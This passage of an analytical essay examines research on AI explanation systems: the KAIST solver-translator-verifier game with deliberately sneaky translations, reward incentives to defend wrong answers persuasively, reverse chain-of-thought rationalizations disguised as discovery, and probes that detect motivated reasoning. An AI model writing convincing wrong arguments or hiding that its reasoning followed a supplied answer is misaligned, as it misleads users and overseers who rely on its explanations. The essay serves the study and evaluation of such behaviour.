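1. In round 0, the untrained translator writes faithful and sneaky translations of the solver's solutions, and the first verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones.
2. In each later round, the translator trains in both roles against the verifier from the previous round. It writes groups of 4 translations of the same solver solution in the same role, and RLOO compares them.
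3. The newly trained translator writes fresh examples on the verifier's half of the problems, and a new verifier trains on these together with stored examples from earlier rounds.

Kim and Lee ran 8 rounds. As in the OpenAI experiment, both models restarted from their original weights in each round while the verifier's examples accumulated. Kim and Lee doubled the weight of the examples from each round to the next, whereas Kirchner and colleagues gave every earlier round an equal share. By round 8, about half of the verifier's examples came from that round and a quarter from the one before, so it trained mostly on the newest deceptions but on enough older ones that it might still detect them.

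Kim and Lee trained the verifier with an objective close to R_V, using a standard classification loss (cross-entropy) for l and adding a small penalty to keep the verifier's scores from becoming extreme. To save computation, they ended the translator's training in a round once the sneaky translations scored higher on average than the faithful ones, comparing them only on problems the solver had got right.

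All the reinforcement learning used rank-1 LoRA, a low-compute technique that leaves a model's existing weights in place and trains a very small number of additional ones. The translator and the solver therefore both remained lightly adjusted versions of Llama-2-7b-chat throughout.

### The reward in practice

The reward that trained the translator departs from the r of the theorem. It starts with the verifier's score in the form of a *logit*, the logarithm of v / (1 − v), which is 0 for a score of one half and about 3 for a score of 0.95. Within each group of 4 translations, Kim and Lee subtract the group's average logit and divide by the standard deviation. The result, v′, measures how convincing a translation is compared with the others in its group. The reward is then:

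- −2 if the translation does not suit its role
- −2 if it suits its role but v′ is 0 or below
- v′ if it suits its role, v′ is above 0, and it is either a sneaky translation or a faithful translation of a right answer
- −v′ if v′ is above 0 and it is a faithful translation of a wrong answer

R_T rewards the faithful translator for defending the solver's mistakes as persuasively as its correct answers. The minus sign in the last case of the practical reward reverses this only in part, as a small calculation shows.

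Suppose the faithful translator writes four translations of one solver solution, all four keep the solver's answer, and the verifier's logits for them are 3, 2, 0 and −1. The average is 1, so the differences from it are 2, 1, −1 and −2. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, √2.5 or about 1.58, gives the values of v′ below. For comparison, the last column uses a simple reward that meets the theorem's conditions. It equals the score v when the answer matches the solver's and −1 when it does not.

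| Verifier's logit | v′ | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong | Theoretical reward in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.26 | −1.26 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −0.63 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −0.63 | −2 | −2 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −1.26 | −2 | −2 | 0.27 |

When the solver is right, the practical reward favours the translations that the verifier finds more convincing, as it should. When the solver is wrong, the second most convincing of the four translations gets the highest reward, and the most convincing gets the next highest. The two least convincing tie for last, even though they would do most to warn a reader.

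Kim and Lee do not report this result, but it follows from the published formula and does not depend on the numbers chosen here. In a group of four, v′ cannot exceed the square root of 3, about 1.73, so a translation that is more persuasive than average and keeps a wrong answer always earns more than −2.

RLOO preserves this ordering during training. When the solver is wrong, the four translations in the example score +0.28, +1.12, −0.70 and −0.70 relative to the average of the other three, so training would make both of the more convincing ones more likely. When the solver is right, the figures are +2.39, +1.54, −1.97 and −1.97, so training favours persuasive writing much more strongly. The minus sign weakens the incentive to defend mistakes convincingly but does not remove it.

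The flat penalty for below-average scores comes from Kirchner and colleagues, who set it at −1. In their game, a helpful prover that lost reward for a convincing wrong solution could do better by solving the problem correctly. The KAIST translator can't, because if it changes the solver's 97 to the correct answer, 95, it fails its role and earns −2, the same as for the least convincing defence of 97.

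Changing the below-average penalty from −2 to 0, while keeping −2 for a changed answer, would reverse the ordering for wrong answers. The rewards in the example would become −1.26, −0.63, 0 and 0, and the rewards for right answers would still favour the convincing translations. Only an experiment could show whether training would remain stable, and Kim and Lee suggest alternative rewards for future work.

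Even a reward that fully reversed the incentive would teach the translator to write less convincingly about wrong answers only if it could detect them itself. The training program sets the reward's sign according to whether the solver was right, but the faithful translator is given only the problem and the solver's text.

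## What the KAIST results do and do not show

Kim and Lee tested their system on 1,024 word problems that they had kept out of training. The accuracies were:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before any training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by the faithful translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both jobs, as in OpenAI's game | 22.3% |

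The translation ended in the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. If the solver wrote one solution per problem, 584 answers were right before translation and 583 after, and the translator changed two answers. Adding a translator barely lowered accuracy, while training one model for both jobs lowered it by 34.7 points. A different sample of 1,024 problems might change either accuracy by about three points, far too little to explain that gap. A second training run might change the single model's 22.3% by more, but the paper gives only one figure for each system.

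### Why the answers survive translation

The prompt nearly guarantees this result, because it supplies the solver's answer. A program that copied the solver's text would keep every answer and score 57.0%, slightly beating the trained translator on both measures. The 99.8% is evidence that the translator follows an instruction, but not that the rewriting made anything easier to check.

The translator could still have failed to keep the solver's answer, because the same weights also play the sneaky role, which requires changing the answer whenever the solver is right. When Kim and Lee reproduced OpenAI's game, the helpful prover's accuracy started to fall partway through a round, as it had in the original. In their own system, answer agreement rose to nearly 100% and stayed there, presumably because copying an answer from the prompt is much harder to disrupt than working one out. That stability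 is probably the paper's most useful finding for a developer.

### The comparison with a single model

The reproduced joint model kept 39% of the solver's accuracy (22.3 out of 57.0), while OpenAI's original kept about 75% (60 out of 80). The legibility tax is so much larger in the reproduction that something besides legibility probably caused part of it.

One possible explanation is that the KAIST model started out weaker. Kirchner and colleagues began with a model that had already practised mathematics, including some of the school problems from the training set, and could apparently solve about 40% of them. The KAIST model began at 9.6%. It wrote its attempts in groups of four, and at that accuracy no more than about a third of the groups would contain any right answers. When a model trains for correctness alone, four wrong attempts all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing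 from the group. In the joint game, four wrong attempts earn different rewards according to how convincing they are, so the model learns to prefer one style of wrong solution to another. Much of the helpful prover's early training may have come from such groups.

Restarting from the original weights in every round puts the joint prover at a further disadvantage. Each time, it has to relearn school arithmetic from 9.6%, while spending half its training on getting answers wrong. The solver was trained only to solve the problems, for up to eight passes through them. Restarting matters little for a translator, which only has to learn to rewrite.

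The joint training also ended after four rounds, while the translator's ran for eight. In the fourth round, the sneaky prover failed to catch up with the helpful one in eight passes through the data, so Kim and Lee stopped. That failure may mean the verifier had become hard to fool, which is the goal of the game. But the helpful prover kept training during those passes, and in the first two rounds its accuracy had fallen after a certain point. Kim and Lee don't say which stage of training produced the 22.3%, and an earlier one might have done better.

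Kim and Lee list several other departures from the original. They used a different reinforcement learning method, rescaled the verifier's scores, and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They made the last two changes to speed up training, which was otherwise too slow. They also trained the verifier with a different loss, which is unlikely to matter much because Kirchner and colleagues found the two losses interchangeable in early experiments.

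The most important difference between the two KAIST systems is that the joint model, like OpenAI's prover, has to reason in the text that the verifier reads, while the other system can reason in the solver's text before the proof begins. As Kim and Lee acknowledge, the comparison changes two things at once, because the other system has both a second set of weights and a place to reason that the verifier does not read.

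A fairer baseline would be one model that starts from the trained solver's weights, reasons privately, and then writes a proof, with only the proof going to the verifier. It would get as many tokens as the solver and translator combined, and the experimenters would choose its best checkpoint using problems outside the test set. If its accuracy fell well below 57%, the advantage would probably come from separate weights. If it stayed near 57%, a private scratchpad would be enough without a second model.

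Even then, accuracy would be only half of the comparison. The 34.7-point loss in accuracy is supposed to come with more legible solutions, but nobody measured how legible the joint model's solutions were. Its proofs might be clearer than the translator's, or worse.

### The library books

The paper follows one problem through training. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The answer is 168. Stripped of their prose, the solutions contain these calculations:

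| Text | Calculations shown | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Solver before training | 3 × 42 = 126 | 126 |
| Solver after training | 3 × 42 = 126, then 42 + 126 = 168 | 168 |
| Faithful translation, round 0 | 3 × 42 = 126, then 42 + 126 = 168 | 168 |
| Faithful translation, round 8 | 3 × 42 = 126 | 168 |
| Sneaky translation, round 0 | 3 × 42 = 126, then 126 + 42 = 168, then 42 + 168 = 210 | 210 |
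| Sneaky translation, round 8 | 3 × 42 = 126 | 126 |

The early sneaky translation is obviously bad. It finds the right answer, adds yesterday's books a second time, and ends by saying that the verifier will be convinced. Eight rounds later, the sneaky translation stops one step early, which is the same mistake the untrained solver had made.

The faithful translation changed in the same way. By round 8, it had lost the addition, the one step that answers the question. It gives today's total as 126 and then the answer as 168, with no explanation. Apart from some wording, the final faithful and sneaky translations differ only in their last line. The sneaky one is wrong but reads more coherently, because its last calculation matches its answer.

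A reader can reject the sneaky version only by going back to the question, noticing that it asks for both days, and adding 42 to 126, which finishes the problem without the explanation's help. The child who accepts only sums with every step laid out would reject both final translations and accept the long-winded one from round 0.

Kim and Lee present the final faithful translation as an improvement because it is much shorter and more direct. They observe that the sneaky translator became sneakier by not combining the two numbers, but don't mention that the faithful translator stopped combining them too. They report that faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. They print only this one problem, so readers can't tell how often the shortening removed a step they would have needed.

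The omission would be expected if the verifier could do the last step itself, because training rewards the translator for the verifier's score, and a line the verifier doesn't need doesn't raise that score. The prompt asks for every step, "ensuring no logical leaps are made", but the reward doesn't enforce this.

The verifier's initial ability is less certain than a single benchmark score suggests. The original report lists Qwen2-1.5B at 58.5% on the standard school problems, but the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), which covers the next generation of the same models, lists it at 46.9%. The lower score would put it about ten points behind the trained solver, though the two scores come from related but different tests. But the library problem is easy.

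The verifier and solver were also fairly close in training compute, which is commonly estimated, roughly, by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens. The verifier's base model had 1.5 billion parameters and 7 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report*. The solver's had 7 billion parameters and, according to *Llama 2*, 2 trillion tokens. By that measure, the verifier had used about three quarters as much compute as the solver. Even the smaller Qwen2-0.5B, which Kim and Lee tried first, had used over 40% as much, because Alibaba trained it on 12 trillion tokens. Both pairings are much closer in compute to OpenAI's equal-sized pairing, which produced hard-to-read solutions, than to the pairing in its main experiment, which had a thousandfold gap.

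Shorter text is a poor sign of legibility. In Roytburg and colleagues' comparison of 12 open models, Magistral-Small wrote some of the shortest chains of thought, and they were the least useful to weaker models trying to finish the problem. OpenReasoning-32B wrote the longest, averaging 5,716 tokens, and ranked second in usefulness. These were raw chains of thought, not rewritten explanations, but shortness is probably a poor sign for explanations too, because a weak reader may be unable to supply a step that a strong writer leaves out.

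The example also shows that faithfulness in Kim and Lee's sense is a weak requirement. The round 8 translation counts as perfectly faithful, yet it omits a third of the solver's written steps. A stricter test would compare the two texts. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a system where one model rewrites a proof in a structured format and another checks it for discrepancies with the original. If the checker finds any, the first model tries again, for up to three attempts in total. This kind of check should catch the missing addition, though it would compare the translation only with what the solver wrote.

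A more basic difficulty with the example is that the trained solver's own text was already clear. It has three numbered steps, each following from the last, and is easier to check than the final translation. If the library problem is typical, the KAIST solver never became hard to read, unlike OpenAI's correctness-trained model, so the experiment does not show whether a translator can explain a solution that nobody can follow.

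### What is missing from the measurements

Kim and Lee did not test the outputs with human readers, which they say they regret. Their evidence for better legibility is their own impression. A test with readers could follow OpenAI's study, in which Kirchner and colleagues told contractors to judge whether the whole solution was correct, not only its final answer. Under that instruction, a careful contractor might well mark down a solution that jumps from 126 to 168.

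The paper also gives no error rates for the verifier on the test problems. It plots average scores during the first two rounds of training, but not how often the verifier accepted right answers or wrong ones. A user would need both numbers. If the verifier accepted 90% of the correct translations and 20% of the wrong ones, about one in seven of the answers it accepted would be wrong. If it accepted 60% of the wrong ones instead, about one in three would be wrong. The published results are compatible with either rate.

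This matters more than it would for a better solver, because the KAIST solver was wrong on about 440 of the test problems (43%). On those problems, the faithful translator still had to argue for the solver's answer and was still rewarded more for convincing arguments. If the trained solver had stopped at 126 books, the sneaky translation from round 8 would have served as a faithful one. Kirchner and colleagues compare this kind of arrangement to *consultancy*, in which a judge hears a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong side.

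The evidence for soundness is also thin. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which Kim and Lee take as a sign that the verifier had become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues saw the same pattern over their rounds but did not trust it, because their sneaky prover shared weights with the helpful one and the sharing might have slowed it down. They therefore trained separate attackers only to deceive. The KAIST translators share weights too, but Kim and Lee report no separate attacks. Each round also ends by training a new verifier, so no translator was trained against the final verifier.

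Two cheaper tests from the OpenAI study would also have helped. In the first, the researchers took equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to a problem and recorded how often the solution the verifier scored highest was right. In the second, they had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of the sneaky solutions to see whether the flaws were becoming more localized. Applying the second test to faithful translations might show whether missing steps like the one in the library problem are common.

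To isolate the effect of the translator's training, the verifier could score two simpler baselines, the solver's raw text and the untrained translator's version. The trained translations would have to do better than both before there was reason to think the eight rounds of training had made the solutions easier for the verifier to check.

Finally, Kim and Lee did not test process faithfulness. Because the translator is instructed to keep the solver's reasoning, readers could easily assume that its output is a tidied record of what the solver did.

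### What a second model costs

Every explained answer takes two generations, one after the other. The solver and the translator may each write up to 2,048 tokens, so together they may write up to 4,096, twice the solver's limit. The translator must also read the solver's text, and the verifier must read the translation. The paper gives no timings or costs.

Three things reduce the burden of adding a translation model. The solver's answer is ready before the translation starts, so a user who doesn't want an explanation need not wait or pay for one. Both models are very small adjustments to the same copy of Llama 2, so a server could hold one full model and swap the adjustments. In the library example, the final translation is shorter than the solver's text.

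The solver could instead use the translator's computation to attempt the problem again, and the verifier could pick the better attempt. That might raise accuracy above 57%, so an assessment of the translator should count any accuracy lost by forgoing the second attempt. The translator would also need more computation to read the output of newer solvers. In Roytburg and colleagues' comparison, the average chain of thought from DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi-K2-Thinking ran to thousands of tokens, well beyond the limit on the KAIST solver. The KAIST experiment did not test translation of text that long.

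Kim and Lee propose testing with human readers as a next step, as well as changing the rewards and the joint game. The International Conference on Learning Representations lists their paper for 2026, with an abstract but no reviews. As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication or a follow-up.

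## Models that write explanations from a known answer

The KAIST translator receives the solver's working along with its answer. Other systems give a model only a question and its solution, and have it write reasoning that is supposed to lead from one to the other. Developers mostly want this text as training material, because training a small model on worked reasoning, known as *distillation*, often takes less compute and works better than having it learn by trial and error. The explanation may be an excellent argument, but it can't be a record of how the model found the answer, because the model was given the answer.

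### A teacher rewarded for what its student understands

Reinforcement learning for correctness works best on models that are already strong, because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward and learns nothing from it. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, avoided this difficulty by training a model to explain solutions instead of finding them. Their 7-billion-parameter teacher, built at the Japanese company Sakana AI, receives a question with its full solution and writes an explanation.

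A program then copies the explanation into the place where a second model, the student, would normally write its chain of thought. The student writes nothing at this stage. The program only records how probable the student finds each token, and computes the teacher's reward:

R = U − 3D

U measures how well the explanation prepares the student for the solution. It is the average log-probability that the student assigns to the solution's tokens given the question and explanation, plus 0.01 times the lowest log-probability of any single token in the solution.

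D measures how much the explanation differs from what the student might have written. At each token of the explanation, the program compares the teacher's prediction, made with access to the solution, with the student's, made from the question and the explanation so far. The difference (a Kullback-Leibler divergence) is zero if the predictions match, and grows as the teacher assigns more probability to words that are unlikely under the student's prediction. D is the average of these differences plus 0.01 times the largest.

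The teacher could score well on U alone by copying out the solution, and it did so when the researchers removed D. The two small extra terms stop the teacher from hiding one difficult step among many easy ones. Without them, explanations grew to nearly twice the length of the DeepSeek-R1 text used for comparison.

The teacher model trained on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and coding problems, then wrote explanations for the same problems. New student models trained on those explanations and completed three tests without the teacher's help. The comparison text came from DeepSeek-R1, and other models had cleaned it up.

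| Student and training text | 2024 American contest | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no further training | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 39.2% |
| 7B, edited DeepSeek-R1 text | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% | 46.6% |
| 7B, teacher's explanations | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% | 49.5% |
| 7B, teacher trained without D | 6.7% | 63.8% | 31.8% | 34.1% |
| 32B, no further training | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% | 53.2% |
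| 32B, edited DeepSeek-R1 text | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% | 71.5% |
| 32B, teacher's explanations | 66.7% | 93.4% | 59.6% | 73.2% |

The students' margins over DeepSeek-R1 are small, and on the 30-problem contest they lead by only one problem. The teacher's result is still impressive because it has about a hundredth of DeepSeek-R1's parameters and taught a student more than four times its size. DeepSeek-R1 did contribute, since the teacher was first trained to imitate examples of its reasoning, and the student used to compute the teacher's reward had also trained on them.

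The reward seems to measure how useful an explanation is for training a student. Cetin and colleagues took 16 explanations of each problem, sorted them by reward into 16 sets, and trained a student on each set. Students trained on higher-ranked sets generally did better, with a correlation above 0.89.

But R doesn't depend on where the solution came from. Suppose three solvers submit the same written solution, which one derived, one guessed and checked, and one copied from a website. The teacher gets the same prompt in all three cases, and any given explanation earns the same reward. A high reward therefore can't be evidence of how a solver got the solution.

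D may even push explanations away from the solver's method when that method is unusual. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by estimating a rough total near 92. A true account of this would probably surprise a student used to adding in columns, so D would penalize the teacher for giving it. An explanation that described carrying the 1 would earn a higher reward.

The prompt also tells the teacher, which already has the solution, to write as if discovering it, showing how it explored, reassessed and backtracked. In the paper's example, the explanation begins "Okay, so I need to find the range" just after a solution that states the range.

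The reward also does not test whether the explanation is sound, and no player in the game is responsible for rejecting a wrong answer. If the supplied solution were 97, U would be highest for whatever explanation made 97 seem most likely to the student.

### Forward and reverse reasoning

In what researchers call *reverse chain-of-thought generation*, a model receives both a question and its answer, and writes the reasoning that connects them. In ordinary chain-of-thought generation, the model receives only the question and writes its reasoning before its answer.

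Forward text takes a lot of compute to produce for hard problems. Developers usually sample attempts and discard those that end in a wrong answer, a method called *rejection sampling*. A model that solves a problem one time in ten needs ten attempts on average to produce one usable text. The reverse method needs about one attempt, but it can produce post-hoc rationalizations, and student models that learn from these may do badly on problems where nobody supplies the answer.

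Training on explanations written from a known answer can lower a model's accuracy substantially, even when every explanation ends correctly. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had one model write two sets of reasoning for the same 935 problems. It wrote the forward set without seeing the answers, and the reverse set after being shown each answer and told to argue towards it. They kept only correct texts, then trained one copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on forward texts scored 95.1% on competition mathematics, about the same as before training, while the copy trained on reverse texts fell to 78.9%. The instruction to argue towards the answer caused most of this drop. When the model saw the answer but had a neutral instruction, training on its texts lowered the score by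 only about a point.

An obvious remedy is to tell the writer to keep the answer to itself. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested this with three measures. One counts how much of the answer's distinctive vocabulary appears in the reasoning. Another estimates how much easier the answer is to predict from the question and the reasoning together than from the question alone. The third, *trajectory anchoring*, compares the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in view:

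A = average over tokens of [ H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far) ]

Here H is entropy, which is high when many continuations seem possible. A is large if knowing the answer makes the text much easier to predict. On the researchers' rescaled scores, telling the model to conceal the answer reduced vocabulary overlap from 41.9 to 40.2 and the predictability of the answer from 52.3 to 50.6, but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5. They suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid mentioning it. The measurements don't establish that mechanism, but they show that text can reveal slightly less of the answer while its wording depends more on the answer.

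### CoTranslator

*CoTranslator* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to turn reverse reasoning, which is written from a known answer, into something like forward reasoning. This translator is an open model with 4 billion parameters, trained further on 35,700 pairs of texts about the same problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote both texts in each pair. The source is reverse reasoning written under an instruction to conceal the answer until the end, and the target is a forward solution that reached the right answer.

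DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the source and the target separately, so they need not share any steps. The translator therefore learns what a successful forward attempt at the problem tends to look like, and this training does not particularly encourage it to preserve the source's argument.

The translator's prompt contains the source text but not the original question or a separate copy of the answer. If it included them, the translator could learn to ignore the source and write a solution from scratch. The translator still sees the answer because the source ends with it, and the prompt asks the translator to preserve that conclusion.

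Tang and colleagues translated reverse reasoning for about 285,500 problems and trained six student models on the results. The table compares each student's average score on six sets of competition math problems with the scores of students trained on the untranslated text or on rejection-sampled forward text.

| Student | Told to conceal | CoTranslator | Rejection sampling | CoTranslator as a share of rejection sampling |
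|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.67 | 27.49 | 27.21 | 101% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 36.90 | 39.24 | 43.06 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 28.65 | 30.52 | 35.59 | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.67 | 36.05 | 43.28 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.88 | 32.22 | 40.36 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 31.26 | 31.99 | 39.47 | 81% |

Translation helped every student, by between 0.34 and 5.82 points. The paper's main result is that CoTranslator retains 95.0% of rejection sampling's accuracy while using an estimated 35.9% of the compute, including the compute for making the pairs and training the translator. The 95.0% figure is for the two 4B students combined, and the other four retained between 80% and 86%. Comparing the methods at equal compute, with rejection sampling run on only as many problems as that allows, would better help developers choose between them.

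Translation produced the largest gains when the researchers switched to a different teacher, Kimi-K3, without retraining the translator. Students trained on Kimi-K3's untranslated text averaged 7.44 (4B) and 10.66 (8B), while those trained on the translated text averaged 26.17 and 29.68. Kimi-K3 tended to reveal the answer early and to mention that it had been instructed to conceal it.

### A repaired argument or a cleaner surface

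Tang and colleagues also used another model, GPT-6 Luna, to check for signs of rationalization. After translation, fewer texts mentioned an expected answer, and fewer used it to skip a step that needed an argument. More texts counted as complete independent derivations, and the answer first appeared later in the text. But every translation was based on reasoning from a model that already had the answer.

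On one reading, the translator repairs the argument and produces a better proof. In the source, the total must be 168 because that is the expected answer. The translation gets 168 by adding 42 and 126.

The other reading is that the translator removes the signs of where the argument came from. It drops the reference to an expected answer, moves 168 to the end and adds plausible hesitation, but does not supply the missing step. Both can also happen, in different texts or in different lines of the same text.

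The labels can't settle the matter, because GPT-6 Luna was instructed to "judge only explicit evidence" and counted a text as taking an answer-dependent shortcut only if it showed that the answer had come from outside. A text that drops the words "expected answer" but leaves the gap in its reasoning may no longer qualify. The label for independent derivations is more informative, since it depends on whether the text gives a self-contained route from the question to the conclusion. But to apply it correctly, the judge must notice gaps in hard mathematics, and *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that fluent reasoning easily sways weak model judges and can mislead strong ones.

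Higher student scores don't prove that the explanations are better, either. Lee and colleagues took 438 reverse texts that stated the answer early. Students trained on them scored 64.2%, against 94.0% for students trained on forward text for the same problems. When they deleted the single line in which each text first stated the answer, about 1.4% of its length, the score rose to 88.8%. This recovered 83% of the loss without adding a step to any argument. CoTranslator's large gains with Kimi-K3 could have a similar cause, since Kimi-K3's text revealed the answer most openly.

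Some evidence suggests that translation involves more than deletion. A student learned less from the output of a 1.7B-parameter translator, trained on the same pairs, than from the untranslated source (9.60 against 17.63). The 4B model without the paired training did even worse (7.39), although its prompt asked for more natural reasoning. If translation only meant deleting a few telltale lines, these models should have found it easier. But small models may simply garble long mathematical texts, in which case we can't infer much from their failures about what the successful translator does.

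On either reading, translation can make the explanation less useful to someone who wants to know how the answer arose. A source that mentions the expected answer at least shows that there was one. The translation may be a much better proof but a less accurate account of how the answer was reached.

### Why wording cannot reveal an explanation's origin

Suppose we give a solver only the problem 36 + 59. In 60% of its texts it adds in columns and gets the right answer, in 20% it gets the right answer by rounding 59 up to 60 and then subtracting 1, and in the other 20% it gets a wrong answer. Rejection sampling discards the texts with wrong answers, so 75% of the remaining texts use columns and 25% use rounding.

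Suppose a second writer knows that the answer is 95 and writes exactly what the solver would have written when it reached 95. Again, 75% of the texts use columns and 25% use rounding. A reader cannot tell which writer produced the texts, even from a thousand of them.

The same holds generally. Write q for the question, a for the right answer and z for a text that includes its own final answer. Bayes' rule gives

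P(z | q, a) = P(a | q, z) × P(z | q) / P(a | q)

The first factor on the right is 1 if z ends in a and 0 if it does not. The result is the forward distribution with the wrong answers removed, which is the distribution that rejection sampling produces. An ideal reverse writer would therefore produce each text with the same probability as a successful forward solver. *RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this equation to argue that showing a model the answer makes good reasoning more likely.

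Unlike the ideal writer, real models that are given the answer announce it early, argue backwards from it or refer to their instructions. Training can remove these failures of imitation. CoTranslator is explicitly meant to match the distribution of rejection-sampled text, so the better it works, the harder it is to tell from its wording that it was given the answer.

A careful prompt can often get a model to write a convincing explanation from a known answer. Lin and colleagues gave a small model the answers to 50 questions that it had failed eight times each. They told it to write a first-person monologue that read as a genuine discovery and did not hint that it had already seen the answer. GPT-5, acting as a strict judge, accepted more than half of the monologues as coherent reasoning that did not reveal this. It wrote that one monologue, about geothermal energy, "shows no signs of relying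 on" the supplied answer, although the small model had picked hydroelectric power when it worked without the answer.

A forward text can also be mistaken for a reverse one. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, 47.4% of the reverse texts stated the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning, but so did 26.6% of the forward texts, since a solver may make a good guess and then check it. An explicit reference to a supplied answer is strong evidence that someone supplied one, but the lack of such a reference is very weak evidence that nobody did.

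### Evidence that would separate the two readings

As an easy control based on Lee and colleagues' deletion, researchers could remove only the sentences that refer to the supplied answer or the instruction to conceal it, then train students on the rest. If those students did as well as students trained on CoTranslator's text, removing such references would be enough to explain the gain. If they did clearly worse, the translator must be contributing something else.

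What the translator adds could still be style, so somebody would also have to examine the steps. Mathematicians could list the gaps in a sample of sources, and other mathematicians who had not seen the sources could check whether the translations fill those gaps with valid arguments. The best problems for this test are those that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed to solve in 16 forward attempts, because a 4B translator that turns a shortcut into a sound derivation there has repaired something difficult. Tang and colleagues already identified these problems among the 12,000 they sampled.

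A harsher test would be to tell the reverse writer a wrong answer, such as 36 + 59 = 97, and translate the explanation it produces. No correct reasoning leads to 97, so the translation could not repair the explanation and keep the answer. If GPT-6 Luna called these translations independent derivations nearly as often as it did the correct ones, the label would be measuring presentation. It is hard to predict how CoTranslator would handle wrong answers, because its training pairs contained only right ones.

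Trajectory anchoring could detect subtler traces of the answer. Tang and colleagues measured how predictable the translations were to DeepSeek-V4-Pro given the question alone. Repeating the measurement with the answer included would show whether the answer makes the translations easier to predict by more than it does real forward text. A large difference would mean that the translator had left traces of the answer, but a small one wouldn't distinguish a repaired argument from a well-disguised rationalization.

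To find out whether an answer drove the reasoning, researchers need to vary what the model writing it knows or inspect that model's internals. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, did both with three small open models. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours option A. If a model chose the hinted option only when given the hint, they labelled its reasoning as motivated. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to identify the motivated cases among texts that never mentioned the hint. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano did with the full text, and probes applied before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano. The probes may not work as well on long proofs, because the study used only explicit hints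 on multiple-choice questions.

With CoTranslator, we know the answer came before the explanation because the researchers put it in the prompt. A solver can also settle on an answer by itself before it writes an argument, but then the prompt doesn't show this. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a model comparing the average speeds of five runners. An estimate from the model's activations put the probability of its eventual answer at 97% from the first step, and the model then wrote ten more steps of correct arithmetic.

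## Turning a model's informal proof into one a computer can check

If a reliable program can check every step of an explanation, it can confirm the answer regardless of where the explanation came from. In the strongest form of the split between solver and explainer, the solver reasons in ordinary language, a translator rewrites its argument in a formal language such as Lean, and a small proof checker accepts or rejects the result. A bad translation may waste time, but it cannot make the checker accept a false theorem. People still have to decide whether the formal theorem is the one they meant, and a proof that passes the checker may not help someone who wants to understand the result.

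### SAT solvers and their proofs

Engineers divided the work in a similar way for SAT solvers, years before language models could write proofs. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for true or false values for its variables that make the whole formula true. Anyone can check the values it finds by substituting them into the formula, but if it reports that none exist, the user needs a proof, because a bug in its heavily optimized code could have made it miss a solution.

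Solvers usually record this proof as a trace in a format called DRAT, which Wetzler, Heule and Hunt introduced in 2014. The trace mainly lists *clauses*, statements such as "a or not b", that the solver derived during its search. It leaves out the reasons for them, which keeps it cheap to write. Suppose a formula requires all four of these clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or c
4. not a or not c

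The trace could consist of just two lines, "a" and "contradiction". A second program then works out the missing reasons and writes a fuller proof in a format called LRAT. In words, its two lines would be:

- Clause 5: a, from clauses 1 and 2.
- Contradiction, from clauses 5, 3 and 4.

If a were false, clause 1 would make b true, which would violate clause 2. So a is true, clause 3 makes c true, and that violates clause 4. An LRAT checker follows these references in order and never has to search for them. It can therefore be simple enough for researchers to prove it correct, which is why Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues introduced the format in 2017. Nobody has to trust the program that fills in the reasons, because the checker rejects the proof if the reasons are wrong.

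The expander can drop clauses that turned out to be unnecessary, and it may justify a clause from different premises than the solver used, so the expanded proof is not a full record of the solver's search. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know that the formula has no solution.

SAT solvers also had something like a legibility tax, because some of their best techniques were hard to log in DRAT. For example, solvers use Gaussian elimination on parity constraints (such as "an odd number of these variables are true"), adding the constraints together like simultaneous equations. A parity constraint on n variables takes 2^(n−1) clauses to write out, so one addition can become a very long stretch of trace. Techniques that exploit symmetry or count how many variables are true were also hard to log. Developers often switched such techniques off when they needed a proof, which made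 the solver slower on problems where they helped. Newer formats such as VeriPB, which uses inequalities instead of clauses, can log several of these techniques compactly.

A DRAT expander needs a trace in which every line is simple enough to justify mechanically, but a translator of mathematical prose can invent the steps that the solver left out or replace the argument altogether.

### Erdős problem 728

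One of the first well-documented cases is problem 728 in an online collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto used two AI systems to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro wrote a proof in English, and Harmonic's Aristotle produced one in Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes problem 728 as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by AI autonomously.

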